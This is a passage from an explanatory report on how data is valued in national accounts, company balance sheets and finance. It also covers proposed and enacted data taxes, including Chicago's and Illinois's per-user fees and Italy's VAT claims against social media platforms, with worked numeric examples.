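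Fernald also thinks that 0.75 percent is too high. When companies made their forecasts in early 2008, they could read in the newspapers that a recession was coming. A forecast based on their 2007 sales would have missed it, so the method wrongly attributes some public knowledge to the companies' private data. He reduces the figure to about 0.5 percent, an adjustment he admits is subjective. The BEA's estimate is about 3 percent.

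The two figures measure different things, so the lower one doesn't show that the BEA's is wrong. Fernald points out that Google's data is not valuable mainly for predicting Google's own revenue. A company can get much better at choosing ads without getting better at forecasting its sales. But Bhutani and colleagues found that better forecasts were associated with significantly higher profits, while employing more data workers was not. This is a reason to doubt that spending on data is a good guide to how much the data contributes.

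The forecasts also suggest that data ages much faster than statisticians assume. Fernald calculates that the companies' data loses 75 to 80 percent of its value each year, compared with a third in the BEA's estimates. At that rate, the country's stock of data would be worth little more than one year's investment. But knowledge of next year's sales probably ages faster than a map or a record of someone's allergies, so one rate is unlikely to suit both kinds of data.

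### The value of the whole company

In *On the Value of Data*, Ciuriak (2023) objects to cost methods more fundamentally. He compares them to the labour theory of value, the idea of Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Karl Marx that a product's value comes from the work put into it. Companies capture most of their data instead of buying it, and he argues that the profits from it far exceed the cost of collecting and cleaning it. The largest collections are never for sale. He concludes that the value of data can be found only in the value of the companies that hold it.

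His rough estimate for the United States goes like this:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rise in the trend share of profits in GDP, 2010–2022 | 1.46 percentage points |
| The same rise in dollars | $371 billion a year |
| Doubled, because older kinds of intellectual property earned a declining share | $741 billion a year |
| Divided by an assumed return of 10 percent | $7.4 trillion |

The result is almost four times the BEA's estimate of the stock of data for 2024. But the doubling is little more than a guess, and profits can rise for many reasons, including weaker competition and slow wage growth.

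The last step, dividing by 10 percent, also makes a large difference. It treats the $741 billion as income that will continue forever, which is possible only if companies keep collecting data. If they stopped, and their existing data lost a third of its value each year, the same income would be worth about $1.7 trillion. That is close to the BEA's $1,966 billion, though partly by luck. The $7.4 trillion is therefore more an estimate of the value of being able to collect data than of the data companies have today.

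Company values would also be an awkward basis for national accounts. They depend on brands, patents, monopoly power and investors' moods, so a stock market boom would look like a surge of investment in data, and a collapse like 23andMe's would look like a loss of it. Some of the profit from data also isn't new output. One of Ciuriak's examples is a company that uses data to charge each customer the most that customer would pay, so that much of its gain is money its customers lose.

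Ciuriak worries that governments will ignore data if official figures value it at only a few percent of GDP. They may, but that wouldn't make the figures wrong. His stronger point is that cost is no guide to which data is valuable. If two companies each spend $300,000 on data and one earns a hundred times as much from it, statisticians will record the same investment for both.

### Data on a balance sheet

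Company accountants are stricter than national statisticians. Under IAS 38, the international accounting standard for intangible assets, a company can record an asset it created itself only if the asset meets several conditions, including that accountants can measure its cost reliably. The standard excludes customer lists and similar items that a company builds up itself, because their cost can't be separated from the cost of developing the business as a whole. The shopping app's histories accumulate as its staff run the app, so the company treats its spending on data as an expense and the histories have no book value.

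A company that buys data can often record it as an asset, because the purchase gives it a price. The broker that paid 50 cents each for copies of the histories could show $500,000 of data on its balance sheet, while the company with the originals showed none.

A takeover has a similar effect. Suppose a larger company buys the app company for $20 million. The app company has $5 million of cash and equipment and, to keep things simple, no other recorded assets. The accounting rules for takeovers require the buyer to list the intangible assets it can identify, at their fair value. If its accountants value the histories by their future contribution, the balance sheet might look like this:

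| | App company's accounts before | Buyer's accounts after |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and equipment | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Shopping histories | $0 | $10.4 million |
| Goodwill (the rest of the price) | $0 | $4.6 million |
| Total | $5.0 million | $20.0 million |

Accounting rules treat data a company buys differently from data it collects, even when the data are the same. An investor comparing two companies could think that one has far more data when it has merely bought its data and the other has collected its own. The rules also make investment in data harder for statisticians to measure. The Eurostat-IMF task team explains that statisticians can survey companies about investment in buildings or software because accountants have already separated it from other spending. For data, statisticians have to start from payrolls.

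Leaving data out of the accounts can distort profits in either direction. In its first year, the app company would report $300,000 less profit than if it had counted its spending on data as an investment. Once the stock of data stopped growing, the two methods would give the same profit, because depreciation would equal new spending. If the company then stopped collecting data and kept using its old histories, it would look more profitable than it was, because its accounts would not show the histories losing value.

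China has gone further in encouraging companies to put data on their balance sheets. Rules from its Ministry of Finance, in force since January 2024, explain how to apply the existing accounting standards to "data resources". A company can record data as an intangible asset if it uses the data itself, or as inventory if it holds the data for sale. It must still meet the usual conditions, such as controlling the data and being able to measure its cost. It can't turn earlier expenses into assets.

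The rules make data more visible, but companies generally record what they spent on it rather than what it could earn. The amounts recorded so far have been small. China's three big state-controlled telephone companies, which were among the early adopters, have records on hundreds of millions of customers, but the data resources they reported were tiny compared with their total assets. A company that got valuable data cheaply, or before 2024, may still report almost no data resources.

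### What data is worth to an investor

Data is easier to connect with money in finance, because an investor who predicts returns more accurately can earn more from the same savings. But the value of the data also depends on what other investors know. A forecast of a company's profits is worth little if everyone else has already seen it and bid up the shares.

Finding out what other investors know would be hard, so *Valuing Financial Data*, by Farboodi, Singal and colleagues, uses the behaviour of asset returns, which already reflects what those investors know and how they trade. An analyst needs statistics such as the average return and how much of the variation in returns the data can predict. If others have already acted on the data, it will predict little of the remaining variation. The method works for data on one asset or many, and for data on investors' mood as well as on companies'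 dividends.

A textbook model with a single risky asset shows the main idea. An investor with wealth *W* chooses how much of the asset to hold, and the most she would pay each year for the data is roughly

*W*/(2γ) × (*m*² + σ²) × (1/*V* − 1/σ²)

Here *m* is the asset's average return above the interest rate, σ² is the variance of that return without the data, *V* is the variance that remains with the data, and γ measures how much she dislikes risk. Suppose *m* is 6 percent, σ is 20 percent and γ is 2:

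| Investor | Share of the variance that the data predicts | Value of the data per year |
|---|---|---|
| Has $1 million | 1% | $2,750 |
| Has $1 million, after many others have used the data | 0.1% | $270 |
| Has $100 million | 1% | $275,000 |

The data is worth a hundred times as much to an investor with a hundred times the wealth, because she can apply the same forecast to more money. In practice the advantage would be smaller, since very large purchases push up the price of the asset. An investor who disliked risk twice as much would pay half as much for the data, because she would put less money into the asset.

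Farboodi and colleagues find that investors differ greatly in how much they value the same data, which suggests that demand for it isn't very sensitive to price. If few investors' valuations are close to the current price, a small increase drives few of them away. If a seller charged both investors in the table $2,000 a year for the data, the one with $1 million would gain $750 from buying it and the one with $100 million would gain $273,000.

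## Taxing data by volume, by revenue or by value

Companies that collect data about people pay income tax on the money they make, but Parsons and Viljoen argue that this misses much of what the companies gain. Income tax counts exchange value, which shows up as a price, but prediction value goes untaxed until it is turned into money. An investor who uses data to pick better shares pays tax when she sells them at a profit. But a company with a free app could record the shopping of millions of people for years and get steadily better at predicting what they buy, while losing money every year and owing no income tax.

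### Late, elsewhere or never

Parsons and Viljoen argue that waiting to tax the app is costly, even if the government eventually gets its share. The owners want a profit, so the app may be taxed once it sells ads or raises its commissions. But at a return of 7 percent a year, $1 that a company saves in tax today grows to $1.97 in ten years.

That sum leaves out what the company spent to get the data. Suppose it spends $10 million on running a free app and deducts this from its other profits, which saves it $2.1 million in tax at a rate of 21 percent. If the data earns $19.7 million ten years later, an ordinary return of 7 percent a year, the tax on that is worth $2.1 million in today's money, so the government gains nothing overall. If the data earns $40 million, the government comes out $2.2 million ahead in today's money, which is 21 percent of the company's gain beyond the ordinary return.

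So a profit tax collected late can still take its share of the exceptional profits that most critics of large technology companies complain about. Advertising and staff training get the same treatment, because companies also deduct their cost at once. A start-up with no other profits does worse, because it has to save its deductions for later years. Parsons and Viljoen accept that other businesses also put off profits while they grow, but think digital companies do it for much longer.

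They also argue that some prediction value never becomes income, because a company uses it to gain economic or political power instead. This claim is harder to test. If the power protects the company's profits, its value will show up in those profits. Other kinds of power may be a serious problem, but a tax of a few cents per record would do little to limit them.

Their case is strongest when the money appears in another country. Under rules that date from the 1920s, the country where a company operates generally taxes its business income, and an investor's home country taxes the gain when she sells her shares. The people who wrote those rules assumed that a company with valuable shares would also have earnings. In Parsons and Viljoen's example, a company with millions of users in Argentina makes no profit, but its share price rises because of the data it collects there. When an American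 investor sells her shares, the United States taxes the gain and Argentina collects no tax. Waiting for the money to appear doesn't solve this problem, so a solution has to consider where the users are, though it doesn't necessarily have to measure their data.

The biggest companies' low tax bills also result largely from tax breaks rather than from prediction value. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) cites effective federal tax rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet and 3.6 percent for Meta, compared with a standard rate of 21 percent. Both companies have been turning predictions into advertising revenue for many years. The tax breaks were worth $75 billion in 2025 to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together, and Congress could repeal them without measuring anybody's data. Prediction value might better explain why OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax, since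 they have no profits, but they also spend enormous sums on computing.

### Reducing harm or raising money

*Defining the goal of a data tax* (Parsons, 2025) defines a data tax as one that a company pays when it collects data, based on how much it collects in a jurisdiction. The tax could aim either to discourage collection that harms people, as a tax on pollution discourages pollution, or to raise money from a kind of value that income tax misses. Economists call the first kind a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. The harm could include the data externality that makes Ana lose privacy when Ben sells his history.

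The two aims generally need different rates. Imagine a company that would collect 100 million records with no tax, and 10 million fewer for every cent of tax per record. Each record does 8 cents of harm to people who have no say in its collection.

| Tax per record | Records collected | Tax revenue | Company's gain before tax | Harm | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cents | 100 million | $0 | $5.00 million | $8.00 million | −$3.00 million |
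| 2 cents | 80 million | $1.6 million | $4.80 million | $6.40 million | −$1.60 million |
| 5 cents | 50 million | $2.5 million | $3.75 million | $4.00 million | −$0.25 million |
| 8 cents | 20 million | $1.6 million | $1.80 million | $1.60 million | +$0.20 million |
| 10 cents | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A 5-cent tax raises the most money, but if each record does 8 cents of harm, the tax should be 8 cents so that the company collects only the records that are worth more to it than the damage they do. Raising the tax from 5 to 8 cents would reduce revenue by $900,000 because the company would collect fewer than half as many records. If each record did only 3 cents of harm, the 5-cent tax would be too high and would stop the company from collecting 20 million records that do more good than harm. The same rate serves both aims only if each record does 5 cents of harm.

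Parsons slightly overstates the case in calling corrective taxes "self-defeating" as a source of revenue, since the 8-cent tax still raises $1.6 million. If the company gave up only 1 million records for each cent of tax, an 8-cent tax would raise almost $7.4 million. That tax would prevent very little harm, which is the right result because nearly all the remaining records would be worth more than 8 cents to the company.

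The choice of aim is also political. As Parsons points out, a corrective tax implies that companies collect too much data and that the government should make them collect less. A tax meant to raise revenue treats data like any other source of wealth and leaves the harm to other laws.

### A dollar per gigabyte

*Taxing Data* (Marian, 2022) proposes a tax on the number of gigabytes a company collects and transmits. Marian argues against taxing data by its monetary value because working out that value would be "an insurmountable, if not a logically incoherent, task". Internet providers already measure how much data their customers use, and governments could do the same. If New York charged $1 per gigabyte, Google would pay $1 for each gigabyte that travelled between its servers and internet addresses in the state. A generous exemption would spare ordinary people and small businesses, and the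 rate could rise with use. The government could require server owners to register, and cut off those who refused to pay.

The proposal solves the Argentine problem, because the tax goes to the country where the users are. But gigabytes measure how much space data takes up, not how much anyone can learn from it. A film service that sent a 3-gigabyte film to a viewer in New York would owe $3, though it would learn little more than that she had watched it. If each of the shopping app's million histories took up a megabyte, they would total about 1,000 gigabytes. The tax on them would be $1,000, although they bring in $4 million a year.

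Critics made this objection to a similar "bit tax" in the 1990s, and almost every government that considered the tax rejected it. Marian replies that the unequal value of data is a reason not to value it at all, and that if the economy starts to measure value in volume, taxes should do the same. The experiments on contribution value suggest that the economy does not measure value this way. About 16 percent of the passages used to train GPT-2 made it worse, and a tax on volume would have applied the same rate to them as to the best ones.

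Companies could also shrink the tax base without learning any less. An app could analyse a customer's purchases on her own phone and send back only the conclusion that she likes camping, which takes a few bytes. She might welcome keeping the raw records on her phone, but the government would collect almost no tax.

Marian expects companies to keep collecting data as long as it is profitable, and counts this as an advantage because a tax that changes nobody's behaviour wastes little. Yet Marian also expects the tax to reduce harm to privacy and democracy, which it can do only by changing behaviour. It would be a poor tool for that because, as Marian notes, a uniform corrective tax works badly when the harm varies. If 100 million guns did $1 billion of damage a year, for example, a tax of $10 per gun would match the average harm but would not deter a criminal. The harm from data varies at least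 as much. A record of someone's HIV test could do more harm than a holiday video, but it takes up far less space, so a tax by volume would charge less for it.

In 2021, New York legislators introduced two bills to tax data. As Parsons and Viljoen describe the state's proposal, the tax would have depended on how many residents a company collected data from, although people sometimes group the bills with taxes on volume.

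### Fifty cents per user

Since January 2026, Chicago has taxed social media companies by the number of people whose data they collect. According to EY's *Chicago's new social media amusement tax is effective January 1, 2026* (2026), a for-profit company that collects data on more than 100,000 people in the city pays 50 cents a month for each person above that number. The tax is officially on the collection and use of consumer data, but the amount of data collected about each person doesn't affect the bill.

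Minnesota's legislators proposed a statewide version in April 2025. A supporter told a committee that platforms make billions from ads and increasingly from "data mining", as the Minnesota House (2025) reported. The Minnesota Department of Revenue's *Social Media Gross Receipts Tax* (2025) estimated that 14 platforms would pay the tax, and that it would raise $45.5 million in its first, partial fiscal year and $99.9 million by 2029. Business groups objected. The Council On State Taxation's *COST Opposes New Excise Tax on Social Media Businesses* (2025) warned that an untested tax would make Minnesota an outlier. The Senate bill went to committee on the day it was introduced, and BillTrack50's *SF3197* (2025) records no further progress.

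Illinois then enacted almost the same schedule of rates. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in June 2026, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. EY's *Illinois budget includes new social media and digital taxes* (2026) gives the monthly rates as 10 cents per user for platforms with 100,000 to 500,000 users in the state, $40,000 plus 25 cents for each user above 500,000, and $165,000 plus 50 cents for each user above a million. (The $40,000 makes sense only if the first 100,000 users are free. Otherwise a platform's bill would drop by $10,000 when it passed 500,000 users.) On that reading, the fee rises steeply with size:

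| Users in Illinois | Monthly fee | Yearly fee per user |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | $20,000 | $0.80 |
| 1 million | $165,000 | $1.98 |
| 5 million | $2,165,000 | $5.20 |

State officials expect the tax to raise $200 million, according to *Illinois Governor Signs Budget, Imposing New Tax on Social Media Companies* (Cortright, 2026). For an extra user in Chicago, a large platform will owe the state and the city a total of $12 a year.

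Counting people is much easier than valuing data, but under a per-person fee a platform pays the same for someone who posts every hour as for someone who logs in once a month. It has no reason to collect less about either of them, though it may have a reason to collect data from fewer people. If the Illinois fee applied to the shopping app and all its million users lived in the state, the app would save 25 cents a month, or $3 a year, by not collecting Ana's data, and would lose only 10 cents in commissions. It could save money in the same way on many other users, but not on all of them, because each history it gave up would make the remaining ones more valuable. The saving per user would also fall to $1.20 a year once the app collected data on fewer than 500,000 people, and to nothing below 100,000.

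A company that needs data only to train an algorithm might therefore track a sample of its users and let the rest use the service in private. This would improve privacy but reduce tax revenue. A platform that uses each person's history to choose their ads would lose more money by doing this.

Both taxes are being challenged in court. NetChoice, a trade group for social media and other technology companies, sued Chicago in March 2026. According to the Sales Tax Institute's *Chicago Rolls Out Social Media Amusement Tax*, one of its arguments is that if other places passed identical taxes, several could charge for the same user. Someone who lives in Indiana and works in Chicago might be counted in both places. In June, city officials said they had not yet included the revenue in the budget because of the lawsuit, according to Beecher Local's *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker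 confident in statewide plan* (2026).

NetChoice sued over the Illinois taxes on September 11. Bilyk (2026), in *Illinois ‘social media tax’ unconstitutional, illegal, lawsuit says*, reports NetChoice's two main claims: that the First Amendment forbids legislators to single out some media for heavier taxes, and that the fee breaks the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 federal law that bars states from imposing discriminatory taxes on electronic commerce. Techdirt's *Illinois’ Social Media Tax Is A Modern Stamp Act* (2026) makes a point similar to the First Amendment claim by comparing the fee to Britain's 1765 tax on printed matter in the American colonies.

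The second claim creates a dilemma for legislators. The more narrowly they target a tax at companies that make their money from personal data, the more it looks like discrimination against online business. A tax on every company that keeps customer records, including supermarkets and banks, would be easier to defend in court but much harder to pass.

### A share of revenue

A digital services tax takes a percentage of what a company earns from users in a country, whether or not it makes a profit there. Governments usually justify it by arguing that users help create the value by supplying data and content, so their country should be able to tax it. France introduced a 3 percent tax in 2019. Britain followed in 2020 with a 2 percent tax on the revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. Canada announced in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, that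 it would scrap its 3 percent tax. President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Most of the companies large enough to pay these taxes are American, and the US government regards the taxes as discrimination.

Several American states now have a narrower version. Starting in January 2027, Illinois will charge a 10 percent tax on revenue from ads that use viewers' personal information. NetChoice's September lawsuits also challenge this tax. Utah, Maryland and Washington have also enacted taxes on digital advertising, and TaxProf Blog's *Illinois enacts several new digital taxes* (2026) notes that Maryland's and Washington's face legal challenges.

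Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, but most of it may have nothing to do with data. For example, two-thirds of a tax on the shopping app's commissions would fall on money the app could have made with a list of bestsellers. A broader tax makes the mismatch worse. Marian describes a proposal by Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, for a 5 percent tax on large companies that profit from Americans' data, including banks, insurers and shops. Hughes estimated that it would raise over $100 billion a year, which would pay each American a dividend of about $300. Raising $100 billion at 5 percent requires $2 trillion of revenue, much of which must come from ordinary lending, insurance and groceries.

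A revenue tax also ignores costs. If two companies each have $100 million in revenue, a 3 percent tax takes $3 million from both. That is a tenth of the profit for a company that makes $30 million, but more than the whole profit for one that makes $2 million. The tax also only partly answers Parsons and Viljoen. It reaches companies that sell ads in one country and book the profit in another, but a free app with no revenue pays nothing.

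Some legislators have tried to tax only the revenue from selling data. In 2017 a bill in Washington state proposed a 3.3 percent tax on sales of residents' personal data. It passed one committee and met with strong opposition from business groups in the next. Like any tax on data sales, it would not have applied to companies that keep their data for their own use.

Senator Chris Murphy's In Real Life Act, introduced in September 2026, would tax platforms based on both their revenue and how they use personal data. MediaPost's *Bill Would Tax Social Platforms That Make Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026) reports that platforms with at least $500 million in ad revenue would pay between 10 and 50 percent, only if they use personal data to recommend content automatically. A platform could avoid the tax by switching those recommendations off.

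Suppose the tax is 30 percent of ad revenue, so a platform that earns $1 billion would owe $300 million. The platform will keep personalized recommendations and pay the tax if they bring in $400 million of its revenue, but will switch them off to avoid the tax if they bring in only $200 million. The platform knows much better than the government what its data contributes, and this tax makes it act on that knowledge without having to report a figure. The tax is an unreliable source of money because the government would receive nothing from platforms that switched off personalization, though that would be a success if the aim is to reduce the use of personal data.

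### Presuming that half the profit comes from data

Taxing the contribution itself would require an estimate for every company. This is not incoherent, as Marian suggests it might be, because Alibaba and Netflix have made such estimates. But a company that had to pay tax on the result would have good reason to run the experiment that gave the lowest figure. Alibaba's homepage data was worth about twice as much before counting the purchases that customers made through search instead. (Italy has tried to assign a value to data in another way, by claiming VAT on free accounts.)

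Every powerful AI system depends on data that people have made, such as Wikipedia, public code and the record of what users click on. Vincent (2026) would therefore have the tax office presume that, if a company makes money from a very capable system, a certain share of its profit came from this common stock. The company could reduce the share by proving that it had licensed its data or obtained it fairly in some other way, and that this data accounted for what the system can do. Outside auditors would check the evidence, including experiments in which the company trained the system on different mixtures of data.

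Vincent gives the example of a system that earns $10 billion a year in excess profits. With a presumed share of 50 percent, the tax base is $5 billion. If the company can account for half of the data behind the system's abilities, the base falls to $2.5 billion. In a 2021 report, Vincent and colleagues suggested estimating how much a company depends on data from its number of users. The new proposal uses the system's measured abilities instead.

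As Vincent says, the 50 percent is a placeholder. A better figure is hard to find because an AI system needs data, computers and engineers, and removing any one of them would cost the company all its profit. The Shapley value would give each of the three a third, but if computers and engineers counted as one input, data would get half. Any figure would depend on how the inputs are grouped, so legislators would have to choose it much as they choose a tax rate.

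Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for an AI dividend, which prompted Vincent's, contains the same number. By Vincent's account, however, Sanders wants the public to own a stake in large AI companies. The public would then have a share of the companies' entire value, so nobody would have to work out how much of it the data contributed.

Vincent's tax could raise the price of data. At a rate of 20 percent, the company in the example saves $500 million a year by accounting for half its data, so it should be willing to pay up to that much for licences on top of what the data is worth to it. But a platform might collect the money for posts that its users wrote, as Reddit does now. Vincent lists other problems, such as who would decide which systems count and the risk that companies gain influence over the auditors. Companies might also train a new model on text generated by an old one and present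 that text as their own data. Vincent would apply the same obligations to such text as to the old model's training data.

### What the tax follows, and who ends up paying

Ramzanali's survey, published in October 2026, lists 34 ways to tax AI. Only three are data taxes: a general one, one on surveillance data and one on data brokers. The survey groups digital services taxes, taxes on surveillance advertising and public ownership with the taxes on AI companies and their products. Most of the others fall on things like data centres, chips and layoffs, which officials can count without valuing data.

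A newer idea is to tax tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. This would have much the same weakness as a tax on gigabytes, because a token of idle chat would be taxed as much as a token of medical advice. Even counting tokens could cause disputes, since different models split the same sentence into different numbers of them. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) quotes the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asking how anyone would identify a single token.

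The shopping app shows how differently these taxes respond to what data contributes. Assume that it makes a profit of $3 million, that all its users live in one state and that every tax applies to it. Then a better algorithm raises the contribution of the same histories from $4 million to $6 million a year, at no extra cost:

| Tax | Tax base at first | Tax at first | Tax with the better algorithm |
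|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per gigabyte | 1,000 gigabytes | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 3.3% of data sales | $500,000 | $16,500 | $16,500 |
| Illinois's fee per user | 1 million users | $1,980,000 | $1,980,000 |
| 3% of revenue from commissions | $12 million | $360,000 | $420,000 |
| 20% of half the profit | $1.5 million | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| 10% of the contribution | $4 million | $400,000 | $600,000 |

Legislators can change the amounts by changing the rates, but the first three taxes would not vary with the data's contribution at any rate. They are also the easiest to collect. Only the last tax rises in proportion to the contribution, but its base is the only figure in the table that the tax office couldn't look up.

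The company that pays a data tax may not bear its cost. Ramzanali lists AI developers, platforms and data brokers as the payers of data taxes, but they could pass some of the tax on. When Britain introduced its digital services tax, Google added a 2 percent charge to advertisers' bills for ads shown there. Marian thinks Google could not easily pass on a tax on gigabytes because it can't tell what each piece of data costs it. But a company can raise its prices or show more ads without tracing the tax to any particular record.

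A charge per user is especially easy to pass on to users, because the platform knows how much tax it owes for each one. It could charge users 50 cents a month, or turn away people who bring in less than the tax. If those people tend to be poorer, and advertisers pay less to reach them, a tax aimed at some of the world's richest companies would deprive poorer users of a free service. Marian would welcome a subscription fee, partly because people would use Facebook less and partly because governments already know how to tax that income.

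A tax on profit is harder to pass on to customers, at least in theory. A company that already charges the most profitable price can't earn more by changing it when the government takes a fifth of the profit. This favours Vincent's design over the others, provided that the tax really falls only on excess profits. AI companies that still lose money would owe nothing.

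## Putting a legal value on one user's data in Italy and California

Legislators who tax data by the gigabyte or by the user can pick a rate without deciding what the data is worth. Two existing laws are harder to apply because they require a valuation. Italy's tax authorities want value-added tax on free social media accounts, so they have to put a monetary value on a trade in which no money changed hands. California lets a shop charge less to customers who share their data, but only if the discount is reasonably related to what the data is worth to the shop. Neither law uses the user's asking price, such as the $50 Ana would want for her history.

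### A sale without money

Value-added tax (VAT) is a sales tax that each business in a supply chain charges its customers. The business subtracts the VAT it has paid its own suppliers and sends the rest to the government. Italy's standard rate is 22 percent. A shop that buys a tent for €100 before tax and sells it for €150 before tax pays its supplier €22 in VAT, charges its customer €33 and sends the government the difference of €11. The customer can't pass the tax on, so she bears the whole €33.

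Barter is subject to VAT as well. If a web designer builds a site for a hotel in return for a week's stay, each has made a sale and owes VAT as if the other had paid cash. Otherwise businesses could avoid the tax by swapping goods and services.

Italy's tax authorities argue that a free social media account is a barter, in which the platform gives the user access in exchange for permission to make money from the user's data. On this view, the platform owes VAT on the service it supplied, while the user owes none because the user isn't running a business. According to Ashurst's *The EU VAT Committee's response to Italy on “Free” Tech services*, the claims come to €887.6 million against Meta, €140 million against LinkedIn and €12.5 million against X.

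The Meta claim covers 2015 to 2021 (Della Valle 2025, *Zero price market e consenso al trattamento dei dati personali*). At a 22 percent tax rate, the claim implies about €4 billion of untaxed services. If 35 million Italians used them each year (a round number for illustration), the services would come to about €16 per person per year, with €3.60 of tax on that amount.

Della Valle cites another Italian scholar, Stevanato, who argues that if access is payment for data, users have income in kind, and the government should in principle tax millions of people on a few euros each. Stevanato also argues that the theory weakens the case for Italy's digital services tax, because platforms that have already paid their users with a service have taken less from the country than it seems.

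### The organ grinder's problem

Under EU law, a service is subject to VAT only if it is directly linked to what the supplier gets in return. In a 1994 case, the Dutch tax authorities wanted VAT from Tolsma, a man who played a barrel organ in the street and held out a collecting tin. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that he owed none, because nobody had agreed to pay him and what people gave had no necessary connection with the music.

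Users do agree to a platform's terms, so their case is stronger than Tolsma's. The payment doesn't have to be money. Alvarez & Marsal's *Personal Data as Consideration?* (2025) cites a 2017 British ruling that customers had paid for a bank's "free" accounts by depositing money that the bank could use.

But the link also has to connect what each user gives with what that user gets. The EU VAT Committee, an advisory body of officials from the member states, considered this in 2018 after a question from Germany. Its *Guidelines resulting from the 111th meeting of 30 November 2018* (2019) record unanimous agreement that a person who lets a company use personal data is not making a taxable sale. The Committee also concluded that the platform's service is not taxable if it offers everyone the same conditions regardless of the quantity or quality of their data. For example, someone who registers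 with a false name and never returns gets the same account as someone who posts every day. Greggi, another scholar Della Valle discusses, replies that this argument is out of date because platforms now record what people do instead of relying on what they choose to reveal.

The guidelines don't bind any country. A more recent opinion also shows that EU law can treat data as payment, at least for other purposes. A German consumer group objected to a 2015 statement on Facebook's registration page that the service "is and remains free". On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Laila Medina advised the Court of Justice that a company can't call a service free if people must let it use their data commercially (Court of Justice of the European Union, *A social network is not free when you pay with your data*, 2026). The judges haven't ruled yet and don't have to follow her advice.

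If they do, Italy will have a useful but incomplete precedent. A court deciding whether "free" is misleading only has to find that the data has some economic value, while a tax office has to determine how much it is worth.

### Three kinds of platform

Italy went back to the VAT Committee in 2025, arguing that platforms had changed since 2018 and that some now vary their service according to the data a user shares. The European Commission's staff analysed the question in Working Paper No. 1118, dated 11 November 2025. Several law firms describe the paper as the Committee's answer, but VATupdate's *EU VAT Committee WP 1118* (2025) shows that it ends by asking the Committee for its opinion. The paper distinguishes three scenarios:

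| What the platform offers | Is the free service taxable? |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same service, whatever data they provide | No, because there is no direct link |
| Users who restrict their data get a reduced service | Possibly, depending on the facts |
| Users can pay a subscription instead | The paid version is taxable, but this doesn't settle the question for the free one |

In the second scenario, a lot depends on why the service is worse. Suppose a social network offers friend suggestions only to people who share their contacts. It can't make the suggestions without the contacts, so the restriction may be purely technical. If the network also stopped people who refused from watching videos, that would look much more like an exchange of data for videos.

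This distinction gives companies a reason to weaken the connection between data and service. Ashurst advises them to avoid "commercial design choices" that remove features from people who share less, and to keep the word "consideration", the legal term for payment, out of their terms of use. A company could follow this advice by giving a full service to people who refuse tracking, which would be good for privacy. It could also follow the advice without benefiting privacy, by offering everyone the same service and as few choices as data protection law allows.

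The third scenario is attractive to a tax office because it includes a price. If a network charges €6 a month for a version without personalized ads and offers a free version with them, each free user's data seems to be worth €6 a month. Stevanato suggested using subscription prices in roughly this way.

The working paper warns against using subscription fees to value a user's data, because the fee may buy something else. Jakoby explains in *Taxable barter-like transactions involving IT user data?* that a tax office first has to find out what the fee covers. If subscribers pay to avoid ads while the platform goes on collecting their data, the fee measures how much people dislike ads. If they also get extra features, it measures the value of those too. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *Data as Consideration?*, the paper rejects any use of subscription prices to value data. Jakoby's and Ashurst's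 accounts are more cautious and leave room for a case in which the fee and the data really are alternatives.

Even then, the fee wouldn't equal what the data contributes. Suppose the network earns €50 a year per user from personalized ads and would earn €35 from ads that used no personal data. The data adds €15, but the network might charge €72 for a subscription because people willing to pay tend to be richer, and advertisers pay more to reach them.

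Alvarez & Marsal conclude that the paper significantly weakens Italy's position, because most large platforms offer everyone the same free service. That reading is fair, but the paper has no more legal force than the 2018 guidelines.

### The cost of the service or the value of the data

Published accounts of the Italian cases differ on what the authorities want to use as the tax base. The Czech tax site danovky.cz describes it as the value of the data. Alvarez & Marsal's 2025 article first describes it as the cost of the service and, two sentences later, as the monetary value of the data. Ashurst, which describes the authorities' argument in detail, gives it as the platform's costs of providing the service.

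Italy's €4 billion figure almost certainly represents the cost of providing the service, not the value of Italians' data. Under the Italian law in force at the time, each side in a barter owed tax on the "normal value" of what it supplied, meaning what an independent customer would pay for it on the open market. For services with no comparable sales, the law, as quoted by Della Valle, used the supplier's expenses in providing them instead.

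The difference could be large. Imagine a network with 10 million Italian users that costs €100 million a year to run. These are four figures a tax office might use:

| Possible tax base | Per user per year | VAT at 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the service, divided among all users | €10.00 | €2.20 |
| What the network would lose if one user withdrew her data | €0.50 | €0.11 |
| What everyone's data adds to ad revenue (€150 million), divided among all users | €15.00 | €3.30 |
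| Price of a subscription without personalized ads | €72.00 | €15.84 |

Under EU law, a sale is taxed on what the supplier actually receives, which for a platform would be the value of the user's data. Della Valle argues that this value is zero, because a platform wouldn't pay anything for one person's data, which is useful only in combination with everyone else's. EU law doesn't let a tax office substitute an estimate, so on this argument there is no definite value, and therefore no payment and no taxable sale.

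This goes too far as economics, because one user's marginal contribution is usually small but not zero. If every user's data were worth nothing because it was worth nothing alone, it would be hard to explain why the total is worth so much.

The argument may be stronger legally. In a 1998 case about currency trading by the First National Bank of Chicago, the Court of Justice held that difficulty in calculating a payment doesn't mean there was none. But in a 2026 case involving the carmaker Stellantis, it repeated that a payment must not be voluntary, uncertain or difficult to quantify, and the value of one person's data is certainly difficult to quantify.

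EU law might also base the data's value on the platform's costs. In *Empire Stores*, another case from 1994, a mail-order company gave goods to people who introduced new customers. The Court valued the introductions at what the company had paid for the goods, since that was what it was prepared to spend to get the introductions. By the same reasoning, if a platform spends €10 per user on a free service to get data, each user's data is worth €10 to it for tax purposes.

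Della Valle objects that the platform's total costs belong to its whole business, not to a trade with one user. The objection has some merit, because the mail-order company bought a particular item for a particular person, whereas a network with 10 million users can add another for perhaps a few cents. Dividing the network's total costs among its users gives the average cost per user, not the marginal cost of adding one, and this difference matters for costs just as it does for data.

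### Italy rewrites its barter rule

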